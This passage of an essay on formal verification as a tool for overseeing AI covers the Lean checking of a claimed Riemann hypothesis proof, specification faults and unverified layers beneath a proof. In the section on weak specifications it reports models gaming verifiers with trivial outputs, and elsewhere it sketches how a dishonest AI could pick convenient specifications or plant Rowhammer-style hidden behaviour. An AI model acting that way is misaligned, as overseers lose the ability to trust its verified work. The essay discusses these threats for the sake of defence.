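4. Several checkers had accepted the export, among them Lean's official kernel and the two checkers that come with proofs of their own soundness.

None of these reasons depends on what anyone thinks of Alpöge or Claude. The certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis but not the statements about Dirichlet L-functions.

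The fourth reason is slightly hard to reconcile with other reports. Maier writes that on the morning of 22 November the official kernel had not yet accepted or rejected the full export, and comparator's kernel stages were still running. Buzzard had said he was waiting for comparator. Perhaps another volunteer's run had finished sooner, or the joint statement refers to the replay of the compiled files, which uses the same kernel. None of these accounts records how Sutherland's own runs on the original export ended.

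Those runs mattered little by then, because the official kernel had accepted every compiled file in two separate replays, and nanoda and con-leche had accepted the export. No checker had rejected anything, and the official kernel was slow because it uses a single thread. Strictly, though, an overseer who had decided in advance to require a complete comparator run should have waited, regardless of the joint statement.

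Two other results supply most of what was missing. The first concerns Robin's inequality, which states that for every whole number n above 5040, the sum of n's divisors is less than e^γ × n × ln ln n, where e^γ is about 1.781. (The inequality fails at 5040 itself, where the divisors add up to 19,344 and the bound is about 19,237.) Mathematicians knew that Robin's inequality is true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is. Somebody had already formalized this equivalence in Lean, so volunteers could combine it with Alpöge's proof, and Maier reports that the combination passed a complete comparator run.

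The formal link between Robin's inequality and the Riemann hypothesis is useful evidence about the statement as well as the proof. Robin's inequality involves only divisors, logarithms and a constant, so a reader who was unsure about Mathlib's zeta function could read the inequality instead. If the definition of ζ had been badly wrong, the link would probably not have existed.

The second result came from a shorter, rewritten version of the same argument, which Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released on 25 November. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. Rubinstein ran comparator in its strictest mode on this edition, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted the proof and the five statements had matched. His computers did not allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's runs used it and gave the same result.

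That result applies to the original with a small qualification, because the two releases use different versions of Mathlib and the same line of text could in principle mean something different in each. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland found the top-level definitions unchanged and some lower-level ones different, and that he had not formally checked whether the two versions are equivalent. Nobody seems to think the Riemann hypothesis changed meaning between them. Still, an overseer who keeps a certificate for years should keep the exact version of the library with it.

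### The 940-page draft

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a different proposed proof, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, described it as entirely human work. Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, had been reading it for months and commenting extensively, and it looked good so far. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing, but Vakil decided to release the draft early and asked people to check it quickly.

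About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the manuscript, found with the help of various AI models. By 25 November, Masullo himself considered it far from ready, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The reports of problems settled little by themselves. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a post by a number theorist who had received several of these AI analyses, gives them little weight because ChatGPT often raises serious-sounding objections to errors that an author can easily fix. A reader has to check whether each alleged error is real, and then whether the author can repair it. Both judgements take expertise, and the second can take months.

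Until somebody does that work, readers have to rely on what they know about the people involved. Vakil cited his faith in Conrad's judgement. Persiflage had heard reports of earlier claims by Masullo that made success seem unlikely, but warned readers to treat this with great caution because the two had never met. Both used reputation to estimate whether a long argument was sound, which is reasonable when there is no better evidence. For Alpöge's proof, better evidence was available within hours, even though that proof was far longer and its author understood it less well.

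The comparison is not entirely fair, because Masullo's draft was unfinished and came out a year ahead of schedule, while Alpöge released completed code. A Lean project with an unfinished step would also have failed, and its list of axioms would have shown `sorryAx`. The advantage of the kernel is that this failure would have been immediate and had a definite cause. But a specialist can find worthwhile ideas in a prose draft even if the proof never works.

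Conrad told The New York Times that it was outrageous of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage disagreed and compared the release to finding a book that contains a proof and taking it off the shelf so that everyone can try to read it.

### How much of a gap did the checks bridge?

The experts who accepted the theorem could not follow the hardest part of its proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that specialists understand well. The estimate is an upper bound on a certain sum over the primes, and it holds on stretches arbitrarily far along the number line. If ζ had a zero to the right of the critical line (real part greater than ½), the sum would exceed that bound. The symmetry of ζ then rules out zeros on the left.

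Almost all the difficulty is in the estimate, which relies on very long chains of "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetric function into another. By 22 November Rubinstein, with the help of three AI systems, had written a 265-page guide to the proof. The guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

So people accepted, with good reason, a result from a prover whose work they could not evaluate. This is the strongest evidence so far that the method works outside textbook examples. But the proof was hard to evaluate partly because it was so long. Sernau's group cut it to 76,000 lines in five days, so much of the original was unnecessary, and a patient team might eventually read the shorter version. A proof that people could not understand at any length would be a harder test for mathematicians, but it would be no harder for the kernel to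 check.

Several things made the case easy, the most important being that the statement already existed. Loeffler, Stoll and Mathlib's reviewers had written and corrected it before anyone had a proof, and they had no stake in whether this one succeeded. Alpöge also chose to use it. If he had supplied his own definition of the zeta function, the volunteers would have had to examine that definition before they could rely on the other checks.

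Because the problem was famous, dozens of people dropped other work and donated computing time, and specialists in Lean's kernels adapted their tools within the day. The theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October attracted far less effort. An organisation that plans to rely on proofs from AI systems will have to pay people to do the work that volunteers did here.

The timing was also lucky, because Breitner had only just finished con-leche when the proof appeared, after starting his first experiments on 30 July. If Alpöge had released the same files in early July, Lean's kernel would still have contained the Collatz bug and several others, and no verified checker could have handled the proof. The volunteers might have reached the same verdict, but they would have had much weaker reasons for it.

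Nobody appears to have tried to cheat. Alpöge released the complete Lean code, and every check that produced a conclusive result gave the one expected of an honest proof. The episode shows that the checks can handle a proof of this size, but it provides little evidence about how well they would work against a capable system trying to get a false theorem accepted.

Finally, there was no deadline for accepting the proof. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they became unconditional theorems once people accepted the proof, but another month's delay would have harmed no one. The volunteers therefore had time to rerun whatever they liked.

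If Alpöge and Claude had proved the Hodge conjecture that week instead, the kernels could have checked the proof just as quickly. But the volunteers would have had to check a statement that needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions, few of which anyone had vetted, and a joint declaration of full confidence the next day would have been reckless.

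## Writing a specification for software that an AI will write

Volunteers could check the Riemann proof quickly because experts had settled its statement years before. Someone who asks an AI system for a payroll program has no such statement to start from, because correctness depends on what the employer wants and nobody has written that down in a formal language. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that only the user can judge whether a specification is right, because the intent exists only in the user's head.

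### Sorting a list

Suppose an overseer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes down the obvious requirement that the output is in ascending order:

```
def Ascending (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

example : Ascending (fun _ => []) := fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

Here `f` is the program, and `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that no number in the output is larger than any number after it. The last line is a complete proof that a program meets the specification if it ignores its input and returns an empty list, since an empty list has no numbers out of order. A program that always returns [7] would also meet it.

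The overseer could add that the output contains the same numbers as the input. But if this only means that every number in one list appears somewhere in the other, a program may turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. In a list of payments, somebody would lose money. The output has to be a rearrangement of the input, which Lean calls `Perm`:

```
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
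```

If a specification requires a program to return a list of numbers rearranged in ascending order, only one output is correct for each list. It must start with the smallest number, continue with the next smallest, and so on. If the program sorts payments by date instead, two payments made on the same day can come in either order, and the user has to decide whether their order matters.

Even for plain numbers, `Sorts` covers only the result. A program could meet it by trying every rearrangement until it found an ascending one, which for 20 numbers could take 2.4 billion billion attempts. It could also use up the computer's memory or send a copy of the list to a stranger and still meet it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, deliberately leave crashes and memory use out of the specifications they study, so that each one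 applies to any programming language. That is a sensible way to divide the work, but somebody still has to write the other requirements. A time limit could be a maximum number of comparisons for a list of a given length. A common secrecy requirement is that an outsider can't tell apart two runs that differ only in the secret.

### Faults and the tests that expose them

The sorting example can illustrate the main ways in which a specification goes wrong.

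| Fault | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | "Ascending" alone permits an empty list | Alter the program and see whether it still passes |
| Vacuous | It covers only lists that are both empty and longer than three | Look for an input that satisfies the conditions |
| Contradictory | The output must be ascending and also identical to the input | Look for an output that satisfies the demands |
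| Wrong about intent | It requires descending order, and the user wanted ascending | Show the user example inputs and outputs |
| Silent on a property | It doesn't limit running time | Run the program on many random inputs and watch what it does |

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) defines some of these categories exactly for programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A specification is strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some valid input. It is infeasible if it allows no output for some valid input, and vacuous if no input is valid.

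One tool shows that a specification is weak by altering the program and using Dafny to check whether the altered version still meets the specification. If it does, the tool looks for an input on which the two versions give different outputs. For example, one program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance, but its specification requires only that the answer is at least 0. The tool replaced the whole program with one that always returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 instead of 0.

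To show that a specification is strong, the tool has Dafny try to prove, without using the program's code, that any two outputs the specification allows for the same input are equal. This automates the argument about two ascending rearrangements.

Silva and colleagues tested 3,910 specifications and found that 3,323, about 85%, were weak. In single-method files from the larger of their two sources, 70.2% of the specifications that the source had labelled strong were weak. In the smaller source, people had assigned the labels by hand and had wrongly called 19 of 218 specifications strong. So reading alone misses some weak specifications, even in short exercises.

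Carefully built systems have the same fault. IronFleet is a verified distributed system whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. According to Silva and colleagues, Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that discards repeated requests, and the altered system still passed verification. If a customer's computer resent a payment because the reply got lost, a system like that could pay twice. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) tested altered versions of 794 real Dafny programs. They examined a subset of the alterations that passed verification and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

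A weak specification, which allows more than one output, is sometimes good enough. For example, several routes between two towns may be equally short, and the user may not care which one the program gives. A specification that allows only one output can still be wrong, such as one that requires a list to be sorted in descending order when the user wanted ascending order.

A specification is vacuous if no input can satisfy its conditions, and every program meets such a specification. As with a theorem's assumptions, an overseer can try to derive a contradiction from the conditions on the input. But the verifier may fail to find a contradiction that exists, so it is better to find one concrete input that satisfies the conditions. Contradictory demands on the output do less harm, because no program can meet them and the overseer loses only time. For example, no program can turn [2, 1] into a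 list that is both ascending and unchanged.

Examples are the best way to involve a user who can't read formal languages. Yang and colleagues discuss the task of sorting only the numbers at positions divisible by three and leaving the rest where they are. Take the list [5, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 2]. If the first position is number 0, as programmers usually count, the program sorts 5, 4 and 2, and the result is [2, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 5]. If the first position is number 1, it sorts 3 and 9, which are already in order, so the list doesn't change. A user can immediately say which result they wanted. *Intent Formalization* describes a tool called TiCoder that works this way. It shows the user tests to approve or reject, and uses the answers to narrow down the candidate programs.

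The examples should include wrong answers. `Ascending` accepts [1, 2, 3] as the result of sorting [3, 1, 2], so a user who looked only at right answers would miss the flaw in the specification. It also accepts the empty list as a result, which the user would reject. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) therefore tests each specification with right outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs.

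Omissions are the hardest faults to find in a specification, because nobody writes a test for something they haven't thought of. Fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of random inputs, can reveal crashes or long delays that the specification doesn't rule out. Philipp (2026) notes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that fuzzing can also expose altered programs that meet the specification but fail the ordinary tests. But random inputs are unlikely to set off behaviour that someone has hidden behind a rare trigger.

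### How much there is to read

Large verified systems show how much of this work falls to people. The operating-system core seL4 has 8,700 lines of C. In an account of a career in formal methods and software testing, Donaldson (2026) reports that the proof that this code meets its specification takes around 165,000 lines. The proof checker's kernel can check the proof, but the overseer has to read the specification.

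A reader can understand the main theorem about CompCert, a verified C compiler, by reading less than a tenth of its 42,000 lines of Rocq. About 6,000 lines are the compiler, 32,000 are the proof, and 4,000 define what programs mean in each of the languages involved. The theorem is that the compiled program behaves as the C program should, so the reader needs only the definitions of C and of the processor's language. CompCert also translates through several intermediate languages, but the reader can skip their definitions because a mistake in them could only make the proof fail.

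That tenth can also contain mistakes that the proof doesn't catch. Silva and colleagues mention that CompCert's definition of one processor's language didn't limit the size of certain numbers written inside instructions, although on the real processor they have to fit into a fixed space.

The saving probably increases with the size of the system. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large verifications which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of its statement. If so, doubling the length of a specification quadruples the length of its proof but only doubles the amount people have to read. That reading still takes them twice as long, because people don't read any faster than they did before AI.

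### What AI systems can now prove

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) measured how well AI models could write a program from a specification they were given, along with a proof that the program met it. The nine models tested solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the Rust language) and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model succeeded.

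Those figures are now out of date. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested GPT-5.4 on 423 of the Lean tasks, of which GPT-5 had solved 22.5% in 2025. With much the same set-up and no reasoning before it answered, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%. When Yao let it reason, search Mathlib and revise its work over ten calls, it solved 60.3%, and with 50 calls it solved 95.0%. So most of the gain came from letting the model work more like a person would. Yao left out the parts of the benchmark with less reliable specifications, such as those that AI had translated from ordinary documentation or from Python.

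A harder test was solved even faster. VeriContest, released in May 2026, is a set of about a thousand programming-competition problems in Rust with expert-reviewed specifications. The best model at the time, GPT-5.5, wrote a correct program on its first attempt for 92% of the problems, a correct specification for 48% and an accepted proof for only 14%. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems for all 1,007 problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792.

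The 14% and the 100% aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof in Verus, while Opus wrote its proofs in Lean and could revise its work. But the group also tested Opus on the 50 problems from the original Verus task with the longest known proofs, and Opus failed only one.

Moving to Lean also meant restating all 1,007 specifications, and each restatement could have introduced a mistake. Test suites confirmed 658 of the restatements. An AI agent reviewed most of the others, but it looked at only 20 from each of two groups that together contained 178. Serbanuta and colleagues found no errors, but 138 restatements were neither tested nor reviewed.

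AI systems have improved less clearly at writing specifications. Yang and colleagues tested models from late 2025 on 164 short problems, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 28%. That figure understates the model's ability, because a specification counts only if an AI model can prove in Rocq that it accepts every correct example, and the best model managed this for only 30% of the specifications written by human experts. In a newer test, *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), the model writes both the specification and the program for 400 problems, and the quality of the specification still limits the final result.

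Now that a proof costs a dollar, price is no longer a good reason for an overseer to accept a short program without one. Most of the remaining effort goes into deciding what the proof should establish.

### Do models exploit weak specifications?

AI models do, at least sometimes, exploit weak specifications. Tan trained a small model by rewarding it when Dafny accepted its programs. On problems kept out of the training, its average reward rose from 0.02 to 0.58, out of a maximum of 1. Tan then read the model's programs. For a puzzle about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the answer be at least 0, and the model returned 0. In another task, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

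The model hadn't tampered with anything. It got no reward if it changed the specification, and its programs met the specifications it was given. But the prompts also described each task in English, so it had the information it needed to do what people wanted.

Tan examined only five tasks in this detail, too few to show how common the behaviour was. Another AI model then rated the specifications, and Tan kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks from a wider collection. During training on these tasks, the reward never rose above 0.25. This fits the idea that weak specifications had inflated the first result, but doesn't prove it, because the filter also removed easy tasks.

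Larger models also exploit weak specifications. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, they judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. Models had given trivial solutions to some of the weak ones. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight sets of tasks in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. Every model tested did this at a noticeable rate in most of the eight sets, and training models to reason by reinforcement learning made it considerably more common. The evidence is indirect because those tasks had flawed goals rather than formal specifications, but a weak formal specification also lets a model succeed without doing what was intended.

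Developers can stop a model from changing the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a check that extracts the specification from the finished program and compares it with the original, clause by clause. A program that passes only because the model weakened the specification receives a lower reward than an unfinished proof that leaves the specification intact. This is a good rule, but it wouldn't have helped in the cowbells example, where the original specification was already too weak.

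If the model writes the specification, there is no original to compare it with. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for a specification that is true of every program or that permits no inputs. Otherwise a model could learn to write an empty specification with a valid proof rather than a meaningful one whose proof fails. The specification "at least 0" isn't quite empty, so catching it also requires the tests with altered programs and wrong answers.

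### When an AI drafts the specification

Most people who want software have never written a formal specification, but they can hire someone who has, or let an AI system write a draft. Some experts used to think specifications would be the easy part. Donaldson quotes Anthony Hall's view that they need only mathematics that any practising engineer should know, but disagrees, based on experience.

If one AI system drafts the specification, writes the program and proves that they match, a misunderstanding of the request can affect all three, and the proof will succeed without revealing the mistake. A dishonest system could deliberately choose a specification that suits the program it intends to deliver. A second AI system can review the draft, but it may miss the same errors as the first. Philipp admits that his own project has this weakness, since almost all its agents were copies of the same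 model.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) proposes a way for people to keep control without writing or reading the full specification. In the summer of 2026, Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, directed AI agents that built a compiler, a small system for running several programs at once, and a chip design. No person reviewed any of the proofs.

The person first writes down the objective in ordinary language. The agents look for inconsistencies, missing cases and things it should exclude, then interview the person and record the answers. The result is a set of requirements, still in prose, with success criteria that everyone has to settle before the work begins, much as a challenge file fixes a theorem.

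The agents also provide certificates, which are short restatements of the specification in simpler terms, each with a proof that it follows from the full version. If the full specification is S and the restatement is S′, the kernel checks that the program meets S and that S implies S′, so the program must also meet S′. Someone who reads only S′ may miss some of what the agents proved, but everything they read will have been proved.

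Certificates can also expose a weak draft. Suppose an overseer asks for two certificates about a sorting program, one showing that the output is as long as the input and the other that sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3]. Both properties follow from `Sorts`, but neither follows from `Ascending`, because a program that always returns an empty list meets `Ascending` and violates both. A system that had drafted `Ascending` could not supply either certificate, however capable it was. Hickey compares the second kind of certificate to an ordinary software test turned into a theorem.

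As with tests of mathematical definitions, the overseer has to choose at least some of the certificates. Otherwise a system could offer "the output is ascending", which follows from both specifications and so doesn't distinguish between them. The overseer also has to read the definitions a certificate uses, such as what counts as a "valid request".

Hickey's certificates come to 1,884 lines of Lean, compared with 5,067 lines for the compiler and 11,001 for the system for running programs, including its applications. That is less to read, but still a lot for someone who doesn't know Lean. Hickey is also reporting on his own method, as an expert reader, and hasn't tested whether other people understand the certificates correctly. His records do support the emphasis on statements. In the mathematical part of the project, the numbered list of errors that the agents and the kernel caught ran to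 256, including overly broad claims and mistakes in formal statements, but no incorrect proof entered the record.

Philipp's project shows more clearly how hard it is to get a specification right. AI agents wrote programs that check the answers of automated solvers. A person reviewed each specification for intent, while other agents searched it for counterexamples. Once a specification was frozen, an agent that found it unworkable could report the problem but was not allowed to edit it. One especially difficult specification failed four of its six reviews before Philipp froze it, although the project's automatic validation had reported complete success every time. Published standards also needed review, and one had a misplaced bracket that made a definition unreadable to a machine.

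Philipp then planted defects to see what would catch them. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary software that enforced the project's rules had six gaps, which he later closed. This is encouraging for formal proof, although the tests covered only attacks that somebody had thought of.

No automatic check could have stopped a program that met its specification but did something harmful. Philipp did not build such a program, but one specification would have allowed one. That specification required that any answer the checker accepts is right. A checker could have a valid proof of that and still secretly reject right answers or copy the data somewhere else. A person reading the specification would have to notice what was missing and ask for more, such as a theorem that the checker never refuses a valid certificate.

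An overseer can make such gaps less likely by specifying everything a program may do as well as what it must do. Necula and Lee's safety policies did this for memory in the 1990s. A specification might allow a sorting program only to read its input and write its result. Sending the input to a stranger would then violate the specification, even if nobody had thought of that possibility. But the specification can only cover actions included in the formal description of the program, and a real computer does things that such a description omits.

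## What a proof about code leaves out when the code runs

In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof can guarantee what a computer will do. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which make things happen in physical machines. Logic can establish what an algorithm does, but we can learn how a machine behaves only by observing it. For example, a computer with a faulty memory chip can print 23 as the factorial of 4, even though Lean can prove that the answer is 24.

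Fetzer disputed a claim by Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, that people could in principle deduce every consequence of running a program from its text. Ardis, Basili and eight other researchers replied with a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), objecting that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had described exactly that aim, and that people should not pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

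*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) discusses some calmer replies. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that the gap between proof and machine becomes very small if the proof goes down to the level of logic gates. A physical AND gate doesn't always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but anyone who denies that the two are usefully related would have to reject physics as well. Barwise treats verification as applied mathematics. The theorem is about a model of the computer, and it applies to the real computer to the extent that the model fits. Computers are a favourable case because people built them and know how they work, but the evidence that the model fits still comes mostly from experience.

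Paulson (2025) concludes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system core, still test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations it doesn't cover, the system's speed, and whether its interface is what people intended.

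Fetzer was right that a proof can't make anyone certain how a machine will behave. A proof can still be very useful to an overseer, because it narrows the question from whether the program works to whether the proof's assumptions hold.

### The layers under a theorem

Even when an overseer has a proof that a sorting program is correct, several other things have to work before a sorted list appears on the screen.

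- The compiler translates the program into machine instructions. The verified C compiler CompCert took about three person-years of work. Another approach is to check one particular translation. In 2013 Thomas Sewell and colleagues proved that seL4's compiled code does what its C source requires, so users of that version don't have to trust the compiler.
- The runtime is support code that allocates memory and reads files while the program runs. Lean's runtime is written in C++ and has no proof. CakeML, a verified compiler for another language, comes with a proof about its memory management.
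- The operating system shares the machine among programs. seL4 has a proof, and the common desktop systems don't. Keeping a proof up to date has also been expensive. Donaldson reports that after seL4's developers added one feature, they needed around a person-year to verify the system again.
- The hardware executes the instructions. Chip makers prove parts of their designs correct, especially the arithmetic, and they had good reason to start. A division error in the Pentium processor cost Intel $475 million in 1994. But a proof about a design can't rule out a defect in one manufactured chip.
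- Connecting code carries data between the proved part and the network or disk. Most projects write their own and leave it unproved.
- People install and configure the system, and they can choose the wrong version or give away a password.

The tools that check these layers have bugs too. Donaldson's group tested commercial programs that hardware companies use to approve chip designs. Some of these programs wrongly reported that two designs were equivalent.

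A proof about one layer can establish something that the proof about the layer above assumes. In the late 1980s a group that included Bevier and Young proved a small compiler, an assembler and a processor design correct in this way. Hickey's AI agents attempted something similar in 2026, and AI should make such stacks much less work to build. Even a complete stack ends in a description of logic gates, though, and someone still has to check whether the actual chip matches it.

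### Where the bugs were

The most direct evidence comes from a 2017 study by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, who reviewed and tested three verified distributed systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the connecting code, three in the specifications and two in the verification tools. They found no mistakes in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, although such mistakes are common in unverified distributed systems.

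Many of the bugs came from mismatches where the verified code met the rest of the system. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that the network never delivers the same packet twice, but the connecting code used a network protocol that can. Fonseca's group then built a tool that focuses its tests on these boundaries. It could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically, and testing was more efficient because the proofs had narrowed down where to look.

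A 2011 study of C compilers found a similar pattern. Xuejun Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers, and looks for differences in the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 compiler bugs, including some in every compiler they tested. CompCert's bugs were in its unproved parts, including the description of a processor's instructions mentioned earlier. In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no case where the newest version of CompCert silently produced wrong code. This is impressive evidence for proofs, though random programs mostly test for accidental errors.

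An assumption can also be missing because nobody thought to model the relevant behaviour. A phone and a Wi-Fi access point agree on a secret key through a procedure that had a proof of security from 2005. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the procedure with a key reinstallation attack.

The phone installs the key when it receives the third of four messages, then sends the fourth as confirmation. If an attacker blocks the fourth message, the access point sends the third one again. Many devices then installed the same key again and reset the counter that makes each packet's encryption different. Roughly, the phone encrypts by adding secret numbers to the message. Suppose the reset makes it add 20 to both 7 and 12, so it sends 27 and 32. An attacker who knows that the first message was 7 can work out that the secret number was 20 and the second message was 12.

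The proof established that the key stays secret and that each side knows who it is talking to, and both were still true despite the attack. The proof's model didn't include the moment when a device installs the key.

Models of programs also leave out ways that processors leak information. The Meltdown attack, published in 2018, worked because some processors carry out instructions before checking whether the program has permission. The processor later discards the forbidden result, but by then the program may have used a secret value, say 83, to choose which entry of a table to read. That read leaves entry 83 in the processor's fast memory. The program then times how long each entry takes to read, and the secret is the number of the entry that arrives soonest.

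seL4 has a proof that programs can't leak information to each other through memory, but that proof excludes timing. seL4's developers had to add a defence against Meltdown for affected processors, like the developers of unverified systems. The proof remained valid throughout, but its description of the processor had no clock.

### The case of lean-zip

In early 2026 an AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. De Moura (2026) reports in a March talk, *Lean*, that the new version, lean-zip, passed the test suite and that the AI then proved it correct, which people had not expected to be possible yet. Liang (2026) writes in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* that Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO worked on it with Claude Code in about 660 sessions between February and April.

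With shorter names, one of the main theorems reads:

```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) (h : data.size < 2^30) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

The theorem means that any data smaller than a gigabyte (2³⁰ bytes) can be compressed at any compression level and then decompressed to the original. A version in Lean's June 2026 presentation replaces the fixed bound with a user-set limit on output size.

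The theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed. Someone who opens a file from a stranger also needs to know what happens when the file is malformed, and this theorem doesn't apply to that case.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the short false proof behind the Collatz bug, tested lean-zip with a Claude agent in April. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, along with tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand based on known weaknesses in zlib. It found two bugs in 105,823,818 runs.

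One bug was a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive contains a number that is supposed to be the size of the compressed data. lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes made it run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the number first. Nobody had proved any theorems about this part of lean-zip.

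The other bug was in Lean's runtime and affected every version of Lean 4 released by then. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It adds these as 64-bit numbers, which return to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file gives n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. The extra data overwrites whatever is next in memory, which is a classic way for an attacker to take over a program. A fix was already pending when Gopinathan published the result.

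The tests found no memory errors in the proved code. Gopinathan rightly calls this the remarkable result, but it is better evidence for Lean as a programming language than for the theorem. The fuzzers mainly tested for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs that nobody has proved anything about.

The proof was correct. One bug was in the runtime, which is separate from the kernel that checks proofs, and the other was in the archive reader, which the proof did not cover. Fixing them doesn't require changing the theorem. But users run the whole program, so a bug in the archive reader can still crash their servers.

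### Why an adversary goes for the assumptions

A theorem about software has the form "if these assumptions hold, the program behaves as specified". If the proof is valid, an adversary can make the program misbehave only by making an assumption false. A more capable adversary can't invalidate the proof, so it will target the compiler, the chip, the connecting code and the people.

Such an adversary can also exploit failures that would almost never happen by accident. The memory error in Lean's runtime occurs only for the 24 largest values of a 64-bit number. If files contained random sizes, about one in 770 quadrillion would trigger it, but an attacker can trigger it by writing the largest possible number into the file.

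Some attacks obey the specification completely. On many memory chips, repeatedly reading the same rows can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. A program proven never to write outside its own memory could still change another program's data, using only reads it is allowed to make. If a dishonest AI system wrote the program, it could include such reads deliberately, and the proof checker's kernel would accept the proof. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, recalls Ken Thompson's demonstration four decades ago that someone can plant hidden behaviour in a compiler, which most people don't inspect.

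The capability gap between an AI system and its overseers affects a proof's assumptions much more than the proof itself. The evidence for an assumption is often that people and less capable systems have tried to break it and failed.

### Cryptography rests on unproved assumptions

Proofs about secure software usually assume that nobody can break the encryption. Cryptographers have proofs about encryption too, but almost all of those for public-key systems assume that some mathematical problem is hard to solve.

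The encryption system that Michael Rabin proposed in 1979 is an example. Its public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it, divides by N and sends the remainder. Suppose someone has a method for recovering messages, and N is 8051. We pick 90 and square it to get 8100, which leaves a remainder of 49. We then give the method 49. It might return 90, which doesn't help. But 7 squared is also 49, and nothing in 49 shows which number we started with. If the method returns 7, we subtract it from 90 to get 83, one of the secret primes. A similar procedure works for larger numbers, and about half of all attempts succeed.

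Anyone who can break Rabin's system can also factor N. A proof assistant can completely check the proof of this, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People believe it is because mathematicians have long tried and failed to find a fast method for ordinary computers. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that public-key encryption depends on "shaky math assumptions" and that AI might break it.

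By then AI had weakened one such assumption. HAWK is a digital signature method that the US standards institute NIST was considering as protection against future quantum computers. Its security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

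Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain symmetry in the lattice. Nobody knew whether this could be done for HAWK's lattice until Claude found such a symmetry. This reduced the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK yet.

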